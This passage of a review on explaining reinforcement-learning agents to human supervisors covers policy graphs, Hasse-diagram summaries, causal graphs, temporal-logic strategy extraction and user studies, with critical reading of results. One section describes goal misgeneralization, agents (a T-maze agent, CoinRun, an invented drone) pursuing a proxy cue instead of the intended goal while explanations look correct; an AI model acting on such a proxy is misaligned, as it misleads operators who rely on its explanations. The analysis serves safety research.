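| Animated clip | 0.9 of 2 | none |
| Filtered answer | 5.2 of 6 | all seven |
| Unfiltered answer | 2.3 of 6 | none |

People did not rate the charts higher than the clips for understanding, reliability or trust. They felt they understood the clips about as well, although they answered fewer than half of the questions about them correctly. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked watching the robots move and complete their tasks.

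The questions suited the charts, which show the robots that remove the obstacle together in one column, whereas a viewer has to catch the right moment in a clip. The study therefore shows that people can find this information quickly on a chart, but not that they could predict the team's behaviour in a new situation. The significance test also appears to treat all 464 answers as independent, although each person gave four. This overstates the certainty, but the gap is probably too large for it to change the result.

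### Asking for a different order

*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) extends the method to answer supervisors who ask why the robots don't do their tasks in another order, for example why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone. The software searches the team's policy graph for a path that fits the requested order. If it finds none, it runs up to ten more simulations, starting with the states closest to the request. If it still finds no path, it reports the first problem, corrects it in the plan and checks again, until it has found every problem.

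In one example, the software gives two reasons why a plan fails: the robots must put out the fire before removing the obstacle, and robot I needs robot III's help with the victim. The word "must" is too strong, because the software has found only that the trained robots never removed the obstacle first in the simulations. This doesn't show whether they are unable to or never learned to, which a supervisor who wants a different order needs to know.

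In a study with 88 people, average age 24, participants used these explanations to judge whether a new plan would work. They answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly on average, compared with 0.6 with an older method adapted for teams. The low score is partly due to missing information, because the older method reports only the first problem in a plan and at least one question depended on the second.

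### When each robot decides for itself

The robots in these two studies had a *centralised* policy, which *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, 2025) describes as one joint policy based on the states of all the robots. In a *decentralised* team, each robot has its own policy and acts on its own observations. Without a shared clock, it may be impossible to tell from the robots' records which of two robots finished its task first.

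In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarise the work of such a team with a *Hasse diagram*, a standard mathematical drawing for things whose order is only partly known. They call the method Hasse Diagram Summarization (HDS). Each node is a completed task, labelled with the robots that did it, and an arrow means one task came before another. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

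An invented rescue mission with three robots shows how the method works. It starts from each robot's own list of completed tasks:

- Robot 1: fire, obstacle, victim
- Robot 2: fire, victim
- Robot 3: stairs, victim

The program takes the lists one at a time. Robot 1's list gives three nodes in a row. Robot 2 also worked on the fire and the victim, so the program adds Robot 2's number to those nodes and draws an arrow from fire to victim. Robot 3's list adds a node for checking the stairs, with an arrow to the victim. The program then removes every arrow that a longer chain makes unnecessary. Here it removes the arrow from fire to victim, because the chain through the obstacle already gives that order.

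```
start → fire (1, 2) → obstacle (1) → victim (1, 2, 3)
      ↘ stairs (3) ────────────────↗
```

Robot 3 may have checked the stairs before the fire was out, between then and the removal of the obstacle, or after the obstacle was removed. One diagram covers all three orders, whereas the 2022 chart could show only one. The diagram also shows which robots depend on others. Once the fire is out, robot 2 has no task until robot 1 has removed the obstacle, so an operator who sees robot 2 standing still need not assume a fault. If robot 3 is slow on the stairs, all three robots will reach the victim late.

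### One diagram, one run

Boggess and colleagues prove that an HDS diagram keeps each robot's tasks in their recorded order and leaves none out. The proof applies to the record of a single run and doesn't cover what the policies might do in later runs. In a simulated rescue mission with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams.

Boggess and colleagues point out that the number of arrows in these diagrams took only six different values. This is little help to an operator, because two diagrams with eight arrows can assign the same task to different robots. The researchers also suggest showing the most frequent diagram as a forecast, but there is no most frequent diagram if each occurs only once.

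For the nine-robot mission, a diagram of one run has eight nodes, including the start. The alternative, a policy graph for each robot, takes 534 nodes in total but covers all 100 runs. Diagrams of all 100 runs would have 800 nodes, more than the graphs.

HDS also records only completed tasks. If a robot waits beside the victim for help that never comes, the diagram shows neither the wait nor the rescue. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) offers a warning signal for such failures. Robots trained on a shared reward should estimate similar total rewards from the same situation. If one robot's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, they may be about to act in conflicting ways. In four simulated environments, starting positions with a large gap between estimates usually exposed more failures than positions chosen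 by random or evolutionary search. The signal is a number rather than a picture, and the method checks it only at the start of a run.

### Better answers, little preference

Twenty people, with an average age of 22.6, compared HDS with side-by-side policy graphs. Each person saw two summaries of each kind and, for each summary, answered whether certain robots could do a task, which robots were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another.

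The researchers had converted each diagram into a table of robots and tasks, with a list of ordering rules in words, so the participants did not see a drawing like the one above. The screen showed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs, with the likelihood of each and a red border around the most likely one. The policy graphs highlighted each robot's most likely sequence of tasks.

With HDS, people answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly on average, compared with 3.1 for the policy graphs, and took about as long. The difference was statistically significant. One reason may be that the highlights on separate graphs can mislead, as an invented set of ten runs shows:

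| Runs | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | fire | fire |
| 3 | victim | obstacle |
| 3 | victim | stairs |

Robot 1's most likely task is rescuing the victim, which it does in six runs, and robot 2's is fighting the fire, which it does in four. Highlighting these tasks side by side suggests that the robots do them in the same run, but no run had this combination. HDS would show the joint plan from the first row as the most likely.

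Yet participants rated HDS higher only on completeness, and only slightly. The other six ratings showed no significant difference, even though the researchers had told participants their scores before asking for ratings. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants were used to flowcharts, which the policy graphs resemble, but did not test this. With only 20 participants, the study could have missed a modest preference in either direction.

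The second study, with 21 people of average age 24, tested written answers instead of summaries. The software derives the answers from many HDS diagrams and uses the word "may" where the order is unknown. For the mission above, the answer would be that the victim comes after the stairs, and that the fire and the obstacle *may* also come after the stairs. The comparison method explained each robot separately, combined the results and never used "may".

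Each participant answered 12 questions, six per method, divided equally among "when", "why not" and "what". Participants did significantly better with the HDS answers on all three types and rated them higher on all seven qualities. The "may" conditions did not slow them down. But one "what" question asked for every task that *could* come next, which a reader can hardly answer from a list of only the tasks that are certain. A "when" explanation can also consist entirely of "may" conditions, as did one with 153 of them for the largest warehouse team, which had four robots and 19 tasks.

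Satisfaction ratings rose along with scores when people compared written answers, but hardly at all when they compared charts with clips or HDS with policy graphs. A designer who chose between those displays on satisfaction alone would have had little reason to pick the one that people used more accurately. Ratings can't replace a test of what people understood. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about the field in general and recommends collecting both. That is sensible because an operator may ignore an accurate display that is unpleasant to use. If the ratings were lukewarm because the displays were unfamiliar, they might improve with practice, but a single survey can't show that.

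Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, propose measures that need no participants, such as how much the rules extracted from two robots' policies differ. These measures could show that two robots have begun to behave alike, but not whether an operator would notice.

### From students to operators

All the participants in these studies came from university mailing lists, and most were young adults. They answered survey questions about simulated robots on grids, where most of the decentralised robots could see only one square in each direction. None of the participants supervised a moving team or decided whether to intervene. An experienced rescue coordinator might get more from the ordering rules than a student would, or might find that the rules leave out important information, such as how long each task takes.

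Some work appears closer to real use, but few results are available. Boggess mentions a separate study that presented Hasse-diagram summaries in augmented reality and found better performance and higher satisfaction, but gives no figures. Kitware's *MIXTAPE*, software developed with US Army funding, is meant for tactical planners and system operators as well as developers. It draws learned policies as state machines, which resemble policy graphs, and analyses when agents coordinate. So far Kitware describes using it on battles in StarCraft II. User studies are planned, but Kitware's account of the software gives no results from them.

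## Graphs of cause and effect in the agent's environment

The first chart of the rescue mission mixed the environment's rules with the team's strategy. A causal graph of the environment shows only how variables influence each other and leaves out the strategy.

A person who knows the task can draw the arrows in a cause-and-effect graph, or a program can infer them from recorded runs. The graph may describe the world, showing for example that wind drains a drone's battery, or the agent's reasons, showing that wind makes the drone turn back. Most of the methods below use a graph of the world to explain the agent, which works only if the agent responds to the influences shown in the graph.

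### A route home in the wind

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses causal graphs to answer "why" and "why not" questions. In its *action influence model*, each arrow is labeled with the action that triggers it. A person draws the arrows, and the software learns the strength of the influences from data.

Suppose the inspection drone has 45% charge left and two ways home. It can take the direct route into a headwind or a longer, sheltered route behind a ridge.

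```
wind ──[direct | sheltered]──→ arrival time ──[direct | sheltered]──→ battery use ──→ reward for

getting home
```

Each variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it, so arrival time has two. During training, the software stores every step the agent takes and uses it to update only the equations for the action taken in that step. These invented flights show how the fitting works:

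| Headwind | Arrival time, direct | Arrival time, sheltered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 12.2 min | 15.1 min |
| 4 m/s | 13.8 min | 15.4 min |
| 6 m/s | 15.8 min | 15.9 min |
| 8 m/s | 18.2 min | 16.6 min |

Fitting a straight line to each column gives

$$T_{\text{direct}} = 10 + W, \qquad T_{\text{sheltered}} = 14.5 + 0.25\,W$$

where $W$ is the headwind and $T$ the arrival time. Suppose the equations for battery use come out at 3% a minute on the direct route and 2% a minute behind the ridge. In a headwind of 6 m/s, the drone takes the sheltered route. The equations give these values for the two chains:

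| | Sheltered (taken) | Direct (not taken) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | 16 min | 16 min |
| Battery use | 32% | 48% |
| Charge left at base | 13% | none, runs flat on the way |

To answer "Why the sheltered route?", the software follows the arrows from the action to the reward. The answer is that this route brings the drone home in 16 minutes using 32% of the battery, and that the goal is to get home. In a longer chain, the software would keep the answer short by including only the variables next to the action and next to the reward.

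To answer "Why not the direct route?", it calculates the second chain and keeps only what differs from the first. It leaves out arrival time because that is the same on both routes. The answer is that the direct route would use 48% of the battery instead of 32%.

Madumal and colleagues' graph has nine variables and four actions from a simplified version of StarCraft II. When someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks, the answer is that more supply depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

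Fitting adjusts the strength of the arrows but can't add an arrow that the person forgot. Someone has to supply the graph, which Madumal and colleagues consider a weakness, although they argue that the direction of an influence is much easier to specify than its size.

### What viewers of StarCraft II understood

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, 30 in each of four conditions. Participants watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing and could ask any number of "why" and "why not" questions about each. They received written answers with the relevant part of the graph. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action.

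One group saw only the clips. Another got an older kind of explanation, which names a variable that the action is likely to increase and comes with a graph. The other two groups got causal chains, one in the basic version and the other with the actions broken down into smaller ones. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so a person who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8 out of 16.

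| Explanation | Average score | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| Causal chains, detailed actions | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Causal chains | 10.90 | 5.5 |

The basic causal chains did significantly better than the clips alone and the older explanations, but the gain was only about one prediction in eight. The detailed version was not significantly better than either. Since the older explanations also came with a graph, having a graph can't account for the basic chains' advantage over them. The study doesn't show whether the graph added anything to the written answer.

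On a five-point scale, people rated the basic chains 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the older explanations for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. They did not feel that they understood significantly better, and their trust did not differ significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust might need longer interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

### Arrows learned from recorded runs

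*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removes the need for a hand-drawn graph. Its program looks for arrows from the current state and action to the next state. The agent's own behavior makes this difficult by creating correlations in the data.

Suppose the drone also receives the time of day, and that in training nearly every morning was calm and nearly every afternoon windy. Battery use then rises with the clock, although clocks don't drain batteries. The program deals with this by testing each possible arrow while holding everything else fixed:

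$$u_i \to v_j \iff v_j \text{ still depends on } u_i \text{ given all the other inputs}$$

Here $u_i$ is a current variable or action, and $v_j$ is a variable at the next step. Flights with the same wind and route use the same amount of battery at 10:00 and 15:00, so the graph has no arrow from time of day to battery use. The test needs a few windy mornings or calm afternoons in the data, and it assumes that the data include every variable that matters.

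Yu and colleagues tried this on a StarCraft II task in which the agent must produce as many soldiers as possible in 15 minutes. The learned graph recovered several rules of the game, for example that a barracks requires a supply depot and produces soldiers. It had no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that bring in money. The agent had rarely tried building more workers, so the data contained too little evidence of their effect.

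When the team skipped the test and used only a neural network's weights, the graph included an arrow from game time to the number of supply depots, because the agent always built more depots as the game went on. In a small artificial environment with known dependencies, the full method identified 99.3% of them correctly, compared with 90.0% for the weights alone.

A missing arrow in a causal graph is easy to misinterpret. For example, in a simulated Moon landing, the method found nothing that influences whether the lander comes to rest. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of suitable data, but also conclude that coming to rest is not an important factor in the policy. The second claim doesn't follow, because a lack of data about what causes an event is not evidence about what the agent takes into account.

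In the soldier-building task, the agent also trained on experience simulated by the learned model. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. It does connect the explanations more closely to the agent, since the agent learned from the same influences that appear in them. But the policy is still a separate network, and the graph doesn't show which variables the policy uses. Yu and colleagues report no user study.

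### CausalXRL: a graph of strategy for experts

Labelling arrows with actions is awkward when one player moves many units at once. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) therefore leaves actions out of its graph for MicroRTS, a small strategy game made for research in which two sides, blue and red, gather resources, build units and fight. The graph's nodes are quantities that experts consider important, such as the number of blue barracks or red heavy units.

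The software replays games by trained agents and records these numbers whenever any of them changes. For every pair of variables, it then fits a model that predicts the next change in one from the current values of all the others. The model adds up many small decision trees and gives a range of estimates instead of a single one. To test for an arrow from variable $j$ to variable $i$, the software compares two predictions:

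$$\tau_{ji} = f_i(x_j = 1, \text{others}) - f_i(x_j = 0, \text{others})$$

The values are normalised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The software repeats the comparison across the recorded states and draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates fall on the same side of zero. For the drone, if stronger wind raised the predicted battery use in nearly every recorded state, the software would draw an arrow from wind to battery use.

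The rule is cautious and can miss an influence that helps in some situations and harms in others. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for such influences within clusters of similar states. They also include game time as a variable during fitting, which guards against the kind of false arrow that Yu and colleagues found, but they hide this variable from the user.

The choice of cut-off affects which arrows appear. A looser one, which uses the middle 90% of estimates instead of the middle 95%, adds arrows from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red heavy units. Bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units under the rules of the game, so a missing arrow doesn't mean that there is no influence.

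Some of the remaining arrows may not be causal. The method assumes that the chosen variables include everything that affects both ends of an arrow, but unit counts don't capture the units' positions or how damaged they are. If blue's ranged units tend to appear when its army is already well positioned, the graph could show an arrow from those units to losses that the position caused.

The interface has three parts: a game board that users can change by clicking, a slider for moving through the game, and a *local* graph for the situation on the board. This graph reuses the fitted models and shows the strength of each influence. Green arrows mean more of one thing leads to more of another, and red arrows mean it leads to less.

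In one example, blue is building a barracks while red produces a heavy unit. The graph has a green arrow from blue barracks to blue ranged units and a red arrow from blue ranged units to red heavy units, which suggests that blue can counter the heavy unit by building ranged units. A blue ranged unit later destroyed a red heavy unit, which fits the graph, but one outcome is weak confirmation.

Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity by using local graphs to predict the agents' actions. They compared the predictions with those of a linear model and a decision tree.

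| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

These results don't measure the fidelity of the graphs people saw. The tested graphs used the environments' original features and included the agent's action as a node, whereas the MicroRTS display has unit counts and no action node. The test also covered only states in which the action had at least one incoming arrow.

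Eight experienced strategy game players, averaging more than 1,000 hours of play, tried the interface. They first watched a game, wrote down the influences they noticed and compared them with the global graph. Then they answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next, with and without the local graph. Without it, they could look back at earlier states and at SHAP attributions. They got all eight answers right with the graph and four of eight without it.

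Zhang and colleagues call these results exploratory. One of their sample questions is which type of blue unit would be affected first if red built more heavy units. A player could read the answer off the arrows, so the score partly measures how well people can read the graph.

The players rated the local graphs between 4.38 and 4.63 out of 5 for understanding, satisfaction and sufficiency. The global graph scored 3.75 for sufficiency, and one player wanted signs on its arrows. The same player was at first confused by two red arrows, one in each direction, between blue's ranged and heavy units. The experimenter had to explain that these units compete for the same production. Those two arrows disappear from the global graph under the strictest cut-off, 99%.

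For trust, the local graphs scored 4.38 on whether the agents would act in line with the explanations. Zhang and colleagues warn that the graphs are meant to match the policy's behaviour in recorded games, not to recover the agent's internal reasoning. A different opponent could change that behaviour, and therefore the arrows in the graphs.

### Right about the world, wrong about the drone

The drone with the clock shows how a correct graph can give a false reason. Since nearly every windy flight in training took place in the afternoon, the drone may have learned to choose its route by the time of day:

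| | Calm | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | direct | direct |
| Afternoon | sheltered | sheltered |

On a windy afternoon, an operator asks why the drone did not fly directly home and is told that the direct route would have used 48% of the battery. This is true, and every arrow behind it in the graph is correct, but the drone would have taken the sheltered route in still air too. An operator who believed the answer would expect the drone to take the sheltered route on a windy morning as well. Instead, it would fly directly into the wind with 45% charge and run out of battery after 15 minutes, one minute short of the base.

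A better method for discovering the environment's rules would not improve the explanation, because it would correctly leave out any arrow from the clock to battery use, and the clock is the one variable the drone relies on. By contrast, the arrow from game time to supply depots is wrong about the game but reflects a real habit of the agent.

Varying wind and time of day independently would show which of them changes the drone's route. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, ran the same kind of experiment with two simulated agents in a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lay at the end of the left or right arm, and the floor was either grass or sand. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the floor type matched the position of the pill, while agent B had trained with every combination.

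| Probability of going left when the pill is on the left | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor type still matches pill position | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Experimenters set pill position independently of the floor | 53.6% | 99.6% |

As long as the floor matched the pill, both agents appeared to go for the pill. When the experimenters moved the pill independently of the floor, agent A did little better than chance, because it had learned to follow the floor. A graph of the environment would be the same for both agents, with an arrow from the pill to the reward and none from the floor.

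*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar case in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected it wherever it was. Training on more windy mornings might correct the drone's behavior in the same way.

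In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal's group acknowledged that the equations in their earlier method model the environment, so they explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The new version adds a small decision tree distilled from the policy, with no more leaves than there are actions. An explanation mentions only variables that appear both on the path through the tree and in the causal chain.

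The group compared how well the old equations and the new tree predicted the agent's next action. The equations contain no policy, so to predict an action from them, the group assumed that the agent picks the one with the largest expected effect.

| Task | Equations (best version) | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
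| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree did better on every task, but only slightly on Lunar Lander. The new explanations also name a later action that the current one makes possible. In a study of 90 people, participants correctly predicted 80% of actions in a simulated rescue by an aerial vehicle with the new explanations, 71% with the older causal explanations and 62% with none. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was not significant in this task, but it was in one where people had to choose their own actions to help the agent (81% against 50%). The study doesn't show how much of the effect came from the tree and how much from naming the later action.

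Filtering the tree's variables through the causal chain can again leave the drone's actual reason out of the explanation. If the drone's tree tested only the time of day, the filter would discard that variable as causally irrelevant.

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) uses one graph to show both what influences the agent's actions and how the environment works. Arrows into the action node represent the policy, and other arrows represent the environment. In the paper's simulated irrigation task, pests reduce the harvest but do not affect how much water the agent uses. A graph of the environment alone would make pests look important to the agent's decision.

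The method measures a feature's importance by changing the feature slightly in a fitted model and calculating how the action would change. This measure includes indirect effects. In a simulated braking task, the policy uses only the distance left to the end point, yet the distance already travelled gets the same peak importance, 0.502, because changing one changes the other. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what would happen if the car were somewhere else, but not to which input the controller uses.

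Wang and colleagues also use recorded behaviour to fit the arrows that lead into the action. If wind and time of day nearly always changed together in the recordings, the fitted model could wrongly show wind as the cause of a decision that depends on the time of day. The remedy is to test the controller itself with combinations of wind and time that are rare or absent in the recordings. A technician can do this on the ground, without waiting for a windy morning, by giving the drone's controller a wind reading of 6 m/s and a clock reading of 10:00 and recording which route it selects.

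## Strategies extracted from recorded runs and written as logical formulas

Testing a controller with unusual readings can show which input drives one decision, but some patterns appear only over a whole run, such as a drone always photographing the far end of the line first and working its way home. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) at the research institute SRI International sort complete recordings into groups and describe each group with logical formulas and a map. They tested this method on simulated battles in StarCraft II.

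### The battles

The agent's force starts at the bottom of the map and has 250 steps to destroy a command centre at the top. Three lanes lead there, and each is blocked half the time. In half the battles, two siege tanks defend the command centre. Two guarded buildings stand halfway up the map, and capturing one can bring reinforcements. The most valuable building is the starport, which supplies aircraft that fly over obstacles and that no enemy unit can shoot down. If all three lanes are blocked, the aircraft are the only way to win.

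Three agents played 1,000 battles each. An expert agent with six hand-written rules destroyed the command centre in 52% of its battles, a neural network trained by RL in 13%, and an agent acting at random in 4%. Because the expert's rules are known, the team could compare them with the extracted strategies.

### From a recording to a cluster

At every step, a program records 51 features, such as whether the agent has aircraft or whether its ground units are advancing. The team chose these features using knowledge of the game and of the expert's rules, which made those rules easier to recover.

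Battles differ in length, so the program converts each one into a fixed-length list of numbers. For features that describe the situation, it uses a discounted count, adding $0.99^t$ for each step $t$ where the feature is true. In a drone flight, "obstacle near" would give 1.99 if it were true only at steps 0 and 1, but 0.73 if it were true only at steps 100 and 101.

For actions, the order matters as well. The program takes every pair $u$ and $v$ and calculates how closely $v$ tends to follow $u$:

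$$\psi_{uv} = \frac{1}{|\Lambda_{uv}|}\sum_{(l,m)\in\Lambda_{uv}} e^{-\kappa(m-l)}$$

Here $\Lambda_{uv}$ contains every pair of steps $(l, m)$ where $u$ occurs at step $l$ and $v$ at a later step $m$, and $\kappa$ is 1. If a drone avoids an obstacle once and returns to base on the next step, the value for "avoid, then return" is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. If it returns three steps after avoiding the obstacle, the value is $e^{-3}$, or 0.05.

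Each of the expert's battles becomes a list of 4,179 numbers. The clustering program starts with every battle in its own cluster and keeps merging the most similar clusters. A standard score, which compares the gaps between clusters with the spread inside them, was best with four clusters for both the expert and the RL agent.

### From a cluster to a formula

*Temporal logic* adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. F means "at some point", G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". A strict "at every step" rule fails if the agent deviates once, so Sequeira and colleagues also allow looser versions, such as "in at least 90% of steps".

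The program fills in two templates. One links a condition to an action that follows it, and the other links an action to the goal at which it stops. This condition-action formula comes from the cluster in which the expert attacks directly, with the feature names simplified:

```
F( NOT centre_defended AND X( G[0,60]( ground_units_target_centre ) ) )
```

In plain English, at some point in the battle nobody is defending the command centre, and the ground units target it continuously for the next 61 steps.

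F only requires the pattern to occur once, so an operator cannot use the formula to predict that the ground units will attack the centre whenever it is undefended. The formula also omits the expert's condition that the centre lane be open, because the template allows only one condition.

To choose among the many possible formulas, the program compares the share of the cluster's battles that satisfy a formula, $p$, with the share of the random agent's battles, $q$:

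$$D = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It ignores formulas that the random agent satisfies more often. These are some of the results:

| Cluster | Pattern | Cluster's battles | Random agent's battles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, starport first | With aircraft available, they target the centre for 61 steps | 100% | 0% | 23.03 |
| RL agent, starport first | With aircraft available, they advance and attack in at least 90% of 101 steps | 39% | 0% | 8.22 |
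| Expert, direct attack | With the centre undefended, ground units target it for 61 steps | 78% | 1% | 3.13 |
| Expert, direct attack | Units get close to the centre | 100% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Expert, route blocked | With forces balanced, ground units target enemy reinforcements in at least 70% of six steps | 3% | 0% | 0.53 |

A pattern can score highly because it is rare in random play, even if it is also uncommon in the cluster. The last pattern is listed among the cluster's best tactics but occurs in only 3% of its battles. Readers need the percentages as well as the formulas to tell whether the agent uses a pattern regularly or only occasionally. The score compares the agent with random play, so it doesn't measure fidelity, which would require testing whether the formulas predict what the agent does next.

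### How cleanly the strategies separated

Sequeira and colleagues watched replays to find out what the clusters had in common. They had set aside a tenth of the battles, which left 900 per agent.

| Agent | Battles | Typical course |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 245 | Route blocked and no starport; often captures a building, then usually loses every unit |
| Expert | 224 | Stays put, or captures one building and then stays put |
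| Expert | 224 | Advances straight up an open route |
| Expert | 207 | Captures the starport and destroys the centre with aircraft while the ground units wait |
| RL | 535 | Tries to capture a building, then wanders around the middle of the map |
| RL | 205 | Loses every unit while attacking a building |
| RL | 158 | Captures the starport, then attacks with aircraft |
| RL | 2 | Too few to describe |

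The expert's clusters are compact and distinct. The RL agent's clusters overlap more, and one of them holds 59% of its battles.

The maps show the same difference. Each place is coloured by the average time at which units were there, from green (early) to blue (late) for the agent's units and from yellow to red for the enemy's. Places that units seldom visited are more transparent. The expert's direct attacks form a clear track up the middle, and its aircraft leave faint lines from the captured buildings to the command centre. The RL agent's units spread over a wide area in every cluster. Averaging can mislead, however, because a place that units visited once early and once late gets the same colour as a place they visited once halfway through.

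Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the RL agent's wandering was indecision, since the search would otherwise have found a formula for it. But none of the 51 features records whether units are in the middle of the map, so the search could hardly have found a formula for a strategy of waiting there.

The formulas for two of the RL agent's clusters also seem to be swapped. One cluster has two battles, so a formula can hold in only 0%, 50% or 100% of them, but its published percentages include 96% and 85%. The percentages for the other cluster, which has 205 battles, are all 50% or 100%. If the formulas are swapped, the tactics that the paper attributes to the 205 battles come from only two battles.

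### A pursuit game, sorted by hand and by program

*Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection* (Allen, 2021), a University of Maryland dissertation, clusters runs without first choosing descriptive features. In its simulated game, an RL-trained pursuer tries to get within 50 m of a moving target. The pursuer's top speed is 2 m/s and the target's can be up to 8 m/s, but the target doesn't try to escape. The pursuer loses if the gap exceeds 1,200 m or 500 seconds pass.

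Allen first sorted successful runs by eye. Looking at the paths of 17 of them, she named five strategies:

- **L-shaped:** approach at a right angle to the target's course, then turn about 90 degrees towards it
- **Direct:** head almost straight for the point of capture
- **Race:** run alongside the target, catch up and turn in
- **Sweep:** approach along an arc
- **Unsure:** improvise an approach

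For the automatic version, a program recorded the outputs of 702 units in the neural network over 500 time steps, or 351,000 numbers per game. A method called UMAP reduced each game to a point on a plane, keeping similar games close together, and a clustering algorithm divided the points into 13 groups. Allen then looked at the paths in each group and named those that had a recognisable shape.

The L-shaped manoeuvre appeared in both versions. The automatic version also produced a group of head-on approaches and several groups of failures, whereas the hand-sorted sample included only successes. Because Allen named the groups both times, the agreement is weaker evidence than if a second person had named them without knowing the first list.

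Allen linked the groups to three starting conditions: the angle to the target, the distance and the target's top speed. In the head-on group, the pursuer started at a favourable angle, ahead of the target, and won every game. In games where the target got too far away, the pursuer had typically started far behind it and at a speed disadvantage. An operator could use links like these to decide whether to start a pursuit.

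Every game in the L-shaped group was also a win. However, Allen chose 13 groups, from a plausible range of 9 to 14, because that number best separated wins from losses. This choice therefore accounts for some of the connection between strategy and result, and new games would be a fairer test. The method also needs the record of a finished game, so an operator can't use it to identify a strategy during play.

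### Which goal dominates in which situation

*Reward decomposition* links situations to goals instead of sorting runs. During training, the agent learns to predict each part of its future reward separately, and it chooses the action with the largest predicted total. In a two-dimensional air-combat simulation from 2024, the parts rewarded pointing at the opponent, getting behind it and keeping a suitable distance. A coloured map shows the size of each part across the possible positions, which are divided into offensive, defensive, neutral and head-on.

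With the aircraft 2 km apart and the opponent on one side, pointing was the largest part in every kind of position except neutral, where getting behind was larger. The policy was inconsistent, because the proportions changed in mirror-image positions, where the same tactics should work in reverse.

These numbers come from the agent's own calculation, so there is no surrogate that could be wrong. But the largest part doesn't necessarily determine the action. Suppose the prediction for pointing is 60 whether the aircraft turns left or right, while the prediction for distance is 10 for left and 15 for right. The map would show pointing as dominant, although distance decides the turn. This is a concern here because the researchers found very similar predictions for all actions in one example.

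### Formulas, English text and trees put to the test

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that make the common claim that temporal-logic formulas are easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested it on anyone but their own authors. It then reports an experiment with 62 adults, recruited from volunteers from the general public and from research groups in *formal methods*, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods and 49 did not.

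Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag, in which a blue team has to bring home a flag without running into stationary red opponents. They also saw a specification for blue's movements in *signal temporal logic* (STL), which makes statements about measured quantities over set periods, such as "from step 0 to step 10, stay left of column 4". They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

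For example, an invented specification for the inspection drone requires it to reach the last pylon within 20 minutes and always stay at least 5 m from obstacles. Many flights that satisfy this specification also get home, but a flight could satisfy it by reaching the last pylon with 3% charge and then come down in a field. That one flight is enough to make the specification invalid as a guarantee of a safe return.

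Each participant judged 30 cases, presented in a mixture of three formats: the raw formula, English text with each statement on its own line and nested parts indented, and a decision tree with the statements as its nodes. Participants earned more for correct answers.

On average they got 13.6 of 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications in the experiment were valid, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored about 50%.

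The format made no significant difference to accuracy, and Siu and colleagues give no separate scores for the three formats. Participants tended to prefer the text. They disagreed most about the trees, which some found the hardest and others the easiest. The text version had no unfamiliar symbols, so symbols can't have been the only obstacle.

Participants more familiar with formal methods scored only modestly higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). They were also very confident, whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A supervisor therefore couldn't have relied on a checker's confidence to tell whether an answer was right, especially if the checker knew formal methods.

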